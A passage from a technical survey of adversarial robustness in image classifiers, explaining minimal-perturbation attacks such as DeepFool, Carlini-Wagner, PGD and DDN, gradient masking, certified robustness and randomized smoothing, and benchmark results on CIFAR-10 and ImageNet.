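The other common measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation of length at most ε, the attacker's budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) connects the two measures with a curve. Let D(x) be the distance from x to the nearest misclassified point, with D(x) = 0 if the network already misclassifies x. Robust accuracy at budget ε is then the share of inputs with D(x) > ε.

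Suppose five images have distances of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Ordinary accuracy is 80%, and robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.15 and 20% at a budget of 0.5. The curve of robust accuracy against budget drops below 50% at the median distance, 0.2, and the area under it equals the mean distance, 0.3.

Robust accuracy at a single budget is only one point on this curve, and the curves of two networks can cross. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of the networks moved by at least five places. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a score of 90% at one budget also doesn't show how small a perturbation can fool the network on the other 10% of images, which are the easiest to attack.

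For random networks, whose average accuracy is only 50%, the natural substitute for robust accuracy is the share of inputs that keep the same prediction under every perturbation within the L2 budget.

### Why the linear estimate can miss

The linear estimate |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Consider the network

f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − 1

at the input (2, 0.1). The output is 1.1 and the gradient is (1, 1), so the estimate is 1.1/√2, or 0.78. A step of that length against the gradient ends at (1.45, −0.45). But the second neuron switches off when x₂ passes zero, and lowering x₂ any further has no effect. The output is still 0.45, so the prediction hasn't changed.

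The nearest point on the decision boundary is the corner (1, 0), at a distance of √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005. The estimate was 23% too low because the function became flatter along the way. If it had become steeper, the estimate could have been too high.

In random networks that satisfy the three conditions described earlier, the true distance is between 3/4 and 3/2 times the estimate. In trained networks it may fall outside this range, so attacks on them usually take many steps.

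### DeepFool

DeepFool applies the linear estimate repeatedly. It moves to the point where the linear approximation reaches zero, computes a new gradient there, and continues until the prediction changes. Since it often converges to a point exactly on the boundary, it then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to cross it.

In the example, the first step reaches (1.45, −0.45), where the output is 0.45 and the gradient is (1, 0). The second step reaches the boundary at (1, −0.45). With the extra 2%, the perturbation has a length of 1.16, which is 16% more than necessary. DeepFool never undoes the part of its first step that lowered x₂ below zero, which was useless.

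When there are more than two classes, the network predicts the class with the highest score. For every rival class, DeepFool divides the gap between the predicted class's score and the rival's score by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then steps towards the class with the smallest ratio. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare the method to Newton's method for solving equations and acknowledge that it may not find the shortest perturbation.

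### The Carlini and Wagner attack

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) turns the search into a minimisation problem. For a chosen target class, the Carlini and Wagner attack looks for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(0, highest other score − target score).

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is positive until the target class has the highest score, and the constant c sets its weight relative to the first. The attack writes each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and adjusts w, so pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

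Choosing c is difficult. In the two-neuron example, with f(x) in place of the gap between scores, c = 1 gives a minimum at (1.5, 0), where the prediction is unchanged. The minimum reaches the boundary only when c is at least 2. If c is far too large, the second term dominates the search, which then tends to find a longer perturbation than necessary. Implementations therefore try several values. The pseudocode in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) runs a binary search over c and keeps the shortest successful perturbation.

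This makes the attack slow. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) found that the best c for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. With the usual settings, the attack needed about 54,000 gradient computations on MNIST.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) fixes the budget ε in advance and searches for a perturbation within it that makes the network's loss as large as possible. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) established PGD as a standard attack. PGD usually starts from a random point within distance ε of the image and repeatedly steps along the gradient of the loss. If a step makes the perturbation longer than ε, a projection shrinks it back to length ε without changing its direction.

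Step size matters because long steps jump over small regions of misclassified points and short ones may not get far enough. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with long steps and shortens them when progress stalls.

PGD and APGD only show whether they can fool the network within a given budget. To obtain a distance, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) starts with an L2 budget of 1, doubling it each time the attack fails or halving it each time the attack succeeds. Once it has a budget that fails and one that works, it narrows the gap by bisection.

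### Adjusting the length during the search

The decoupled direction and norm attack, or DDN, adjusts the budget during a single run. Each iteration of Rony and colleagues' algorithm has three parts:

1. Take a step of fixed length along the gradient of the loss, however long or short that gradient is.
2. Reduce the permitted length by 5% if the previous point fooled the network, and increase it by 5% otherwise.
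3. Rescale the perturbation to exactly the permitted length, and clip the pixels to the valid range.

The steps get shorter over the run, and the attack returns the shortest perturbation that worked. In the two-neuron example (without clipping), it starts with a permitted length of 1. The first iteration uses a length of 1.05 along the original gradient and fails. The second neuron is now off, so the next gradient points only along x₁ and turns the perturbation that way. The second iteration succeeds with a length of 1.10 and the third with 1.05, which is 4% above the minimum length.

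On MNIST, 100 iterations of DDN found perturbations about 4% longer on average than those of the full Carlini and Wagner attack, using roughly 1/540 as many gradient computations.

Later attacks refine the same idea. The Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack tracks the shortest successful perturbation found so far and shrinks the permitted length towards it. Scionis and colleagues adapted APGD in the same way and set its initial length with the linear estimate. ALMA and PDGD use a penalty like Carlini and Wagner's but adjust its weight during the run, which avoids the slow search over c.

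### AutoAttack

An attack that works on one image may fail on another. AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), therefore runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of APGD with different losses. The third, FAB, uses linear approximations to search for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, changes parts of the image at random and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradients.

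AutoAttack's fixed settings make results from different papers easier to compare and prevent evaluators from weakening the test by choosing poor ones. But AutoAttack evaluates one perturbation budget at a time, and its result is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

### Masked gradients

A network can have a decision boundary close to an input and still give gradients that don't lead there. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes how several defences had appeared robust for this reason. Gradients can be useless in three ways:

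- *Shattered* gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence includes a step function.
- *Stochastic* gradients change from one evaluation to the next because the defence changes the input or the network at random.
- *Vanishing or exploding* gradients are too small or too large for the attack to use.

The third kind can arise without any change to the decision boundary. Multiplying the output of the two-neuron network by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same, but the gradient of the usual training loss then contains the factor e⁻¹¹⁰⁰. A computer rounds this to zero, so the gradient gives PGD no direction in which to move the input. DeepFool still works because it divides the output by the length of the output's gradient, which cancels the factor of 1,000.

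Several checks can reveal the problem. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) lists three:

- An attack with many small steps should do better than a single step.
- An attack that uses the network's gradients should do better than one that only borrows perturbations from another network.
- Accuracy should fall towards zero as the budget grows. With a large enough budget, the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else.

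*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds that gradient-based attacks should beat gradient-free ones. Plotting the loss around an image also helps. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) does this for a recent defence and shows a loss surface with many spikes and local minima. Switching off the defence's randomness made the surface much smoother, though one significant local minimum remained.

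Failing any of these checks is strong evidence of gradient masking, but passing all of them is weaker evidence that there is none. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample to a widely used list of five signs of gradient masking, in which masked gradients still caused the apparent robustness.

### How much do weak attacks overstate robustness?

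Rony and colleagues ran three attacks on the same networks. The table gives the networks' accuracy under each attack. In the last column, an image counts as misclassified if any of the three attacks succeeded within the budget.

| Network and L2 budget | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | DDN | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 1.5 | 81.8% | 42.1% | 45.2% | 40.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 0.5 | 38.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
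| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 0.5 | 64.7% | 57.1% | 56.9% | 56.1% |

If we used only DeepFool, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network would seem to resist more than a third of attacks at a budget where it actually resists almost none. DeepFool's median distance for this network was 0.42, about 3.5 times the median of the shortest perturbations any attack found. But on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's median was only 14% longer than DDN's. The error depends on the network, so no fixed adjustment can correct old DeepFool results.

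AttackBench compares many more attacks under equal conditions, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network for each image. Its *optimality* score compares each attack with an ideal one, which uses the shortest perturbation that any attack found for each image. A score of 100% means the attack matches this ideal on every image, and 0% means it finds no perturbation that changes a prediction within the range of sizes considered. The score is relative to the attacks in the benchmark, so even 100% doesn't prove that the perturbations are the shortest possible.

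In tests of L2 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, DDN and APGD had the highest average score, 92.9%. Two DeepFool implementations were listed among the weakest attacks. The better one averaged 40.6%, although it scored 67% on the network without a defence. Scores differed most on a network with masked gradients, where DeepFool scored about 1%, DDN 83% and the best version of APGD 96%. An attack that is generally strong can therefore be noticeably worse than another on a particular network.

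The strength of a test also depends on which implementation of the attack it uses, so the attack's name alone doesn't show how strong the test was. On ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues measured an L2 optimality of 95.9% for one library's version of APGD and 36.2% for the original code, which used a different loss by default.

Scionis and colleagues used 17 networks to build combinations of attacks, then tested the combinations on 13 others. For L2, the combinations consisted of ALMA, PDGD and two versions of their modified APGD. At the standard budgets, robust accuracy under their strongest combination was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack, and never higher. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network, which had a robust accuracy of 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination.

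AutoAttack's L2 results are therefore usually, but not always, close to the best available estimates. The new combinations contain only attacks that rely on gradients, so, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge, they can't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, partly to handle such defences.

### Exact distances and simple certificates

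Since a ReLU network is linear on each region of input space, the exact distance from an input x to the nearest decision boundary can in principle be computed. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) presents an algorithm for this called GeoCert, and *FairProof* (2024) describes the L2 version. The search begins in the region that contains x and lists the region's flat faces by their distance from x. It takes the nearest face, and if that face belongs to the decision boundary, its distance is the answer. Otherwise, the search crosses into the neighbouring region, adds that region's faces to the list and again takes the nearest.

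In the two-neuron example, the nearest face is the line x₂ = 0, at a distance of 0.1. After crossing it, the search finds the boundary at the corner (1, 0) and returns its distance, 1.005. The search can also stop early, because the distance to the latest face is always a lower bound on the distance to the boundary.

The search takes a lot of computation because it has to visit every region that is closer to x than the boundary is. In a random network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, the boundary is typically about 0.67 units away from an input of length 28. A perturbation that short can switch any combination of the 20 neurons that are easiest to switch, so this rough count already gives 2²⁰ regions, or about a million. With 1,000 hidden neurons, it gives more than 10²⁵.

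A certificate takes less computation if it uses only the linear region containing the input. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) computes the input's distance to the decision boundary of that region's linear function and its distance to the region's nearest face. The smaller of the two is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. In the two-neuron example, the bound is 0.1, a tenth of the true distance. The bound is much looser for wide networks, because some neuron is almost always close to switching. In the random network with 1,000 hidden neurons, the nearest face is typically only about 0.001 units away.

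Lipschitz bounds avoid the search through regions. If the output never changes faster than L per unit of distance, the minimal distance is at least |f(x)|/L. In the two-neuron example the steepest slope is √2, so the bound is 0.78. The linear estimate gave the same number. It failed as an attack, but it is valid as a certificate here because the network is nowhere steeper than at x.

For deeper networks, L is hard to compute. A common substitute is the product of the largest factors by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. This product is never less than L, so it is safe to use, but it can be far too large because a single vector is unlikely to be stretched the most at every layer. In a wide random network with ten hidden layers as wide as the input, each square matrix can stretch some vector by a factor of about 2, which gives 2¹⁰ for all ten. But the gradient at a typical input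 is only about 1/32 long, so the certified distance is about 33,000 times shorter than the linear estimate.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives useful certificates for large networks by replacing the network with a different classifier. For an input x, the smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, many times over, and returns the class that the original network f predicts most often. Let p_A be the probability of that class under the noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that g gives the same prediction everywhere within an L2 distance of

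R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

A linear classifier shows where the formula comes from. Suppose its boundary is at a distance t from x. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that component is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The prediction therefore stays the same under the noise with probability p_A = Φ(t/σ), so t = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula gives exactly this distance. The theorem shows that no other classifier with the same probabilities has a smaller robust radius after smoothing. No larger radius can be proved without more information about f.

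In practice, the probabilities must be estimated from samples. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure, with 100,000 noisy copies of each image and a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. The procedure computes a lower confidence bound on p_A, substitutes it for p_A in the simpler radius formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and gives no certificate if the bound is 0.5 or less.

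Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network predicts "dog" for 99,000 of the 100,000 copies. The lower bound on p_A is then about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29, or 0.57. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, the noise is about 13.9 long, or 24 times the certified radius. As with linear functions, if a prediction usually survives random perturbations of one length, it is only guaranteed to survive deliberately chosen perturbations that are much shorter.

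The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ, or 0.95 in this example. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) similarly says that certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 samples.

The certificate applies to g, not to the original network f. Suppose f makes an error only inside a tiny ball 0.1 units from x. An attack on f can find that ball, but random noise in thousands of dimensions almost never lands in it, so g may still have a certified radius of 0.57 at x.

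Smoothing an ordinary network also tends to give very small radii or none at all. The theorem covers any base classifier, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) points out that useful radii in practice require a network trained to cope with noise. Randomized smoothing is therefore mainly a way to build a robust classifier, and it is of little use for measuring how far inputs are from an ordinary ReLU network's decision boundary.

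### Why published distances are hard to compare

Two papers can report very different distances even for the same network and attack. The simplest reason is that they use different pixel scales. Dividing the distance by ‖x‖ removes this difference, but not the effect of normalisation. Many networks first subtract an average value from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation. For an image with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, dividing by the standard deviation makes every distance four times as large. Subtracting the mean also shortens the image vector but not the perturbation, so the relative perturbation size more than doubles.

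Clipping to valid pixel values can only lengthen the shortest perturbation, since it rules out some directions. For example, most MNIST pixels are completely black and can't become darker. The random-network theorems don't restrict the perturbed input this way.

Rounding to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file matters most at high resolution. A perturbation of length 0.3, spread evenly over a 299×299 colour image, changes each value by only about 0.15 levels, so rounding would erase it. Rony and colleagues rounded at every iteration of DDN so that the perturbations it found would survive. This may be why DDN's median distance on ImageNet was larger than DeepFool's, 0.32 against 0.27.

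Papers also differ in how they treat misclassified images. Robust accuracy gives these images a distance of zero, DeepFool measures their distance to the nearest change in prediction, and some studies leave them out. If a network misclassifies 22.6% of its test images, counting them as zeros lowers the median distance to the 35th percentile for correctly classified images.

Failed attacks create a similar problem. On MNIST, DeepFool found a perturbation for only 75.4% of images, with a mean length of 1.97. Leaving out the failures makes the network look less robust, because the missing images are probably harder to attack. To calculate the median, Rony and colleagues instead assigned each failure the distance from the image to a uniform grey one, and obtained 2.29.

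The distance also depends on which wrong class the attack must reach. On CIFAR-10, the mean L2 length of DDN's perturbations was 0.15 when any wrong class would do, 0.29 for a specified wrong class, and 0.41 for the hardest class for each image. The random-network theorems correspond most closely to the any-class case, since a two-class network has only one other prediction to reach.

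## How vulnerable are trained networks in practice?

*RobustBench*, a ranking by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.78% of test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0.00% if an attacker may change each image by an L2 distance of up to 0.5. The best network in the ranking, trained to resist such perturbations, has an accuracy of 84.97% under the same limit. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each colour value by about 2.3 levels out of 255.

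### Ordinary training

Zero accuracy at one budget doesn't show how close the decision boundary is. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) measured the minimal distance with seven attacks, including a new one that repeatedly corrects the direction of DeepFool's perturbation. The new attack found a median distance of 0.09 for both an ordinary CIFAR-10 network of the same design as the one in RobustBench and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

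Three other attacks gave medians of 0.10 or 0.11 on both networks, so the true values are probably not much smaller, though they could be somewhat smaller. The shortest perturbation normally meets the boundary at a right angle, so the cosine between it and the gradient there is 1. On the CIFAR-10 network, this cosine was 0.80 for the new attack and 0.21 for DeepFool.

These distances describe the network's geometry. A practical attack needs a somewhat larger change to survive rounding to the 256 levels of an image file.

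Architectural details have a modest effect. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a MobileNet with and without pooling layers. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, raised the median distance from 0.16 to 0.21 in the ResNet-18 and from 0.20 to 0.23 in the MobileNet.

The data set matters much more. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced the FAB attack, reports a mean distance of 0.21 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 1.00 for an ordinary MNIST network, even though MNIST images have a much smaller L2 norm.

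### Adversarial training

Each step of adversarial training first attacks the network by searching for a perturbation of each image that raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The table gives some of RobustBench's results for CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5. WideResNet-28-10 has about 36 million parameters and WideResNet-70-16 about 267 million.

| Network and year | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
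|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| PreActResNet-18, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 88.67% | 67.68% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 90.90% | 74.50% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | with extra real images | 94.74% | 80.53% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 2021 | with generated images | 91.79% | 78.80% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2021 | with generated images | 92.41% | 80.42% |
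| WideResNet-28-10, 2023 | with better generated images | 95.16% | 83.68% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | with better generated images | 95.54% | 84.97% |

The adversarially trained WideResNets in this table use Swish, a smooth function similar to ReLU. But ReLU networks can become robust too. A ResNet-50, whose standard design uses ReLU, reaches 72.91% in the same ranking.

The ranking has hardly changed since 2023. In July 2026, Bunzel noted in *VanillaBench* that the newest model in RobustBench dated from 2024. The order at the top also depends on the attack. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, has a robust accuracy of 84.33% in RobustBench's table, just behind the leader, but Bunzel gives 87.28% for it under AutoAttack. The figures probably differ because RobustBench's table uses the best known estimate of robust accuracy, which can come from an attack designed for a particular defence.

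Stronger attacks could still lower these figures. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced one of AutoAttack's four attacks with their own, the estimate fell only from 82.3% to 82.1% for a strong network, but from 67.6% to 63.4% for an older one.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network on perturbations from their attack and compared it with one trained on perturbations from DDN. At a budget of 0.5, the two networks had almost equal robust accuracy, 68.1% for theirs and 67.5% for the DDN-trained network. At 0.3, theirs reached 83.1% and the other 78.1%. The median distance to the boundary was about 1.01 for their network and 0.71 for the DDN-trained one.

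### How do these distances compare with ‖x‖/√d?

For pixel values between 0 and 1, ‖x‖/√d is the root-mean-square pixel value. A mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance, so we can calculate ‖x‖/√d from the means and standard deviations commonly used to normalise each data set. For CIFAR-10, the three colour channels have means of about 0.49, 0.48 and 0.45 and standard deviations of about 0.25, 0.24 and 0.26. This gives a root mean square of 0.54 and a typical L2 norm of 29.7. The same calculation gives a root mean square of 0.33 for MNIST and about 0.50 for ImageNet, where a 224×224 image has a typical norm of about 196.

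The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 is therefore 0.93 times ‖x‖/√d, or 1.7% of the image's norm. The next table expresses the measured distances in the same way. The MNIST distances are means and the others are medians.

| Data set and training | Distance | Share of ‖x‖ | Multiple of ‖x‖/√d |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.00 | 11% | 3.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.24 | 24% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.09 | 0.30% | 0.17 |
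| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 1.01 | 3.4% | 1.9 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.09 | 0.05% | 0.18 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.41% | 1.6 |

For a random linear function with two classes, the median multiple is 0.67. Ordinary training on photographs therefore seems to bring the boundary about four times closer than random weights do, although part of this difference comes from the number of classes. An attacker who can choose among many wrong classes needs a shorter step.

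To allow for this, suppose a classifier gives each class an independent random linear score. The distance to the boundary is then the gap between the two highest scores divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. The median multiple is 0.29 with ten classes and 0.15 with a thousand. In pixel units, these medians are 0.16 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for ImageNet, while the ordinary trained networks had 0.09 on both. So on photographs, the networks' median distances are within a factor of two of those for random linear classifiers.

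This agreement supports the scale that the random-weight theory predicts, but not the theory's mechanism. Training changes both the gaps between scores and the gradients, and their ratio could end up near the random value by coincidence. The agreement does not hold on MNIST, where the mean multiple for ten random linear scores is 0.38, about an eighth of the trained network's. De Palma and colleagues found a similar contrast between the two data sets.

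Under L2 perturbations of size up to 0.5, about 35% of random two-class linear functions and about 7% of ten-class ones would keep their prediction for a given CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary trained network keeps a correct prediction on almost no images, and the best robust network does so on 85%. All three cases are compatible with a boundary at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, because that expression doesn't specify the constant factor and 0.5 is too close to ‖x‖/√d to distinguish the cases.

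Adversarial training mostly changes the constant multiplying ‖x‖/√d. It increased the CIFAR-10 network's median distance to the decision boundary about elevenfold, to 1.9 ‖x‖/√d. Only about one in a thousand random ten-class linear functions would have a boundary that far from a given image. Training can find such unusual weights without contradicting the theorem, which is about most random draws. Even so, a perturbation of 3.4% of the image's norm is enough to change half of this network's predictions.

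### What does robustness cost?

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of all 20 robust CIFAR-10 networks in RobustBench's L2 ranking with that of ordinary networks. On average, the robust networks scored 7.7 percentage points below the best ordinary classifier, which reached 99.5%. Much of this gap comes from differences in architecture. The average gap was 3.5 points when the robust networks were compared with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and 4.0 points for the nine with an exact match.

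The most robust recent networks are now almost as accurate on clean images as ordinary networks of similar design. The top-ranked network has a clean accuracy of 95.54%, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary network in the same ranking. This comparison favors the top-ranked network, which is larger and was trained on additional generated images that might have improved an ordinary network as well.

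Networks that resist larger perturbations lose more accuracy on unperturbed images. In RobustBench's max-norm ranking for CIFAR-10, attackers may change every colour value by up to 8/255, so a perturbation can have an L2 length of up to 1.74. Robust networks in this ranking lose an average of 7.6 percentage points compared with similar ordinary networks.

Extra data appears to help more than extra parameters. Adding real images raised the robust accuracy of a 2020 WideResNet-70-16 by 6.0 points. With the 2023 training method, going from 36 million to 267 million parameters added only 1.3 points. The smaller 2023 network is also 4.9 points better than the 2021 network of the same design, although other changes to the training may have contributed.

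Adversarial training also takes more computation. If the attack takes ten gradient steps, each weight update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one. Some training schedules reduce this computation. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained their network on ordinary images for 200 passes through the data and used perturbed images only in the last 60, with at most six iterations of their attack.

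Adversarial training is harder to optimise, and Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*. They assume that the attack switches few neurons on or off, so the network's scores are linear along the perturbation while the loss is curved. Each step of a simple gradient attack then multiplies the strongest components of the gradient by a constant factor, so the gradient grows exponentially with the number of steps. It grows fastest on images where the scores change steeply and the prediction is uncertain. A few such images dominate the training updates and make the weights oscillate. Standard L2 attacks reduce this imbalance by rescaling the gradient at every step.

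Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks switch neurons in ways that are hard to predict. Their formula still matched the measured perturbations well in 16 ReLU networks.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right with a certified radius at least as large as the perturbation budget. A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack (*LiST*, 2026). Both must be measured on the same network, however, and the networks with the highest accuracy under attack are not the ones with the highest certified accuracy.

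*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) obtained strong certificates from networks whose output never changes by more than their input does. Their layers use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so multiplying the layers' Lipschitz bounds gives a much tighter bound than it does for an ordinary network. The networks are closely related to ReLU networks but use absolute values in place of ReLU.

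Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues improved randomized smoothing in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). They add noise to the image, remove most of it with a diffusion model and then classify the result. The diffusion model leaves errors behind, so they train the classifier on the errors most likely to make it misclassify the image.

| Data set | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy (radius) |
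|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 81.7% (0.14), 68.6% (0.28), 55.8% (0.42) |
| CIFAR-10 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 75.2% | 69.6% (0.25), 62.8% (0.5), 46.6% (1.0) |
| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues, 2 billion parameters, trained for a small radius | 57.0% | 41.2% (0.14) |
| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues, 2 billion parameters, trained for a large radius | 41.0% | 22.4% (1.0) |
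| ImageNet | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 74% (0.5), 64% (1.0) |

On CIFAR-10, an older smoothing method in Hedayatnia and colleagues' comparison does slightly better at a radius of 0.5, with 63.4%. That is more than 20 points below the best result against attacks. Some of the gap may come from attacks that miss perturbations, and some from overly cautious certificates or the restrictions that make certification possible.

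The ImageNet result for smoothing is more striking, because a radius of 1.0 is about twice ‖x‖/√d. The 64% comes from only 100 images, so its standard error is about five percentage points. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier, not to a single ReLU network. Certifying one image requires passing 10,000 noisy copies of it through a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million. The networks of Hu and colleagues need only one pass, and their guarantees don't depend on random samples.

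Hu and colleagues also varied the network's size. On 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1.0, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, then barely changed with 128. Among networks with a billion parameters, those with 32 layers did best.

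In random networks, by contrast, width has almost no effect on the typical distance to the boundary, so the gains here come from how training uses the additional parameters. The gains are also consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's argument that fitting data smoothly requires a large network. Even the two-billion-parameter model is smaller than their speculative estimate of the size needed for ImageNet.

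Enlarging a network reliably improves its robustness only if there is enough training data. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered it at 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With generated images, the larger network reached 54.9% at 0.42. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline without generated images to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes robust around its training images but less so around new ones.

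### Does the relative distance shrink at higher resolution?

If the boundary is at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, raising the resolution should leave the absolute distance roughly constant and reduce the relative distance. In ordinary networks, the median absolute distance was 0.09 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many coordinates. The relative distance was 6.6 times smaller on ImageNet, close to the predicted factor of about 7.

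But this comparison changes the pictures, the network and the number of classes as well as the resolution. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes, which alone would halve the distance if the class scores were random linear functions.

The two experiments described earlier that resized the same images give better evidence. In the one by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, if the L2 distance needed to fool a network stayed constant, the mean squared error needed would fall by a factor of 39 between 64×64 and 400×400 pixels. The error did fall, but that alone doesn't establish the rate.

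Adversarial training kept the relative distance roughly constant on Shafahi and colleagues' enlarged MNIST images, so a decline like 1/√d is not inevitable for trained networks.

The smoothing results are consistent with this. At a radius of 1.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 64% of ImageNet images but only 46.6% of CIFAR-10 images, even though ImageNet is the harder task. This may be because neighbouring pixels in a large photograph share much of their information, which makes noise easier to remove. But the ImageNet system also used a much stronger classifier, so resolution may not be the main cause.

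### Transformers and other networks without ReLU

Evidence on modern architectures comes mainly from max-norm attacks, because RobustBench has no L2 ranking for ImageNet. Its max-norm ranking lets attackers change each colour value by up to 4/255. Vision transformers and convolutional networks perform similarly in this ranking when their training is similar. In one 2023 study, researchers trained two networks that don't use ReLU, the transformer Swin-L and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L. Swin-L had a robust accuracy of 59.56% and a clean accuracy of 78.92%, while ConvNeXt-L had 58.48% and 78.02%.

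The training method makes a much larger difference. A ViT-B, another vision transformer, had a robust accuracy of 34.40% in a 2022 study. A 2023 version with a convolutional first stage and a different training method reached 54.66%.

Replacing ReLU and convolutions doesn't remove the vulnerability, since even the best transformers lose about 19 percentage points of accuracy under attack. But we can infer little about L2 distances from these results. A perturbation of 4/255 in every coordinate of a 224×224 colour image has an L2 length of 6.1, about 68 times the median distance for the ordinary ResNet-50. Resistance to every max-norm change of 4/255 guarantees resistance only to L2 perturbations shorter than 0.016.

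The smoothing experiment, which used the vision transformer BEiT-v2 as its ImageNet classifier, gives one direct result for L2. With the classifier's original weights, an earlier version of the method certified 62% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 74% after Hedayatnia and colleagues' additional training. A transformer can therefore be part of a classifier with substantial L2 robustness, but the noise and the diffusion model also contribute, so the result doesn't measure how close the transformer's own decision boundary is. RobustBench's rankings don't include vision-language models, which connect images with text.

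## Why does ordinary training leave ReLU networks vulnerable?

Adversarial training can produce accurate networks that are much more robust, but ordinary training doesn't find them. The theorems that explain why are mostly about two-layer networks and artificial data. In some, training leaves part of the random initial weights in place, and the random-weight argument still applies to that part. In others, the learned weights make the network fragile.

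### Weights that training never changes

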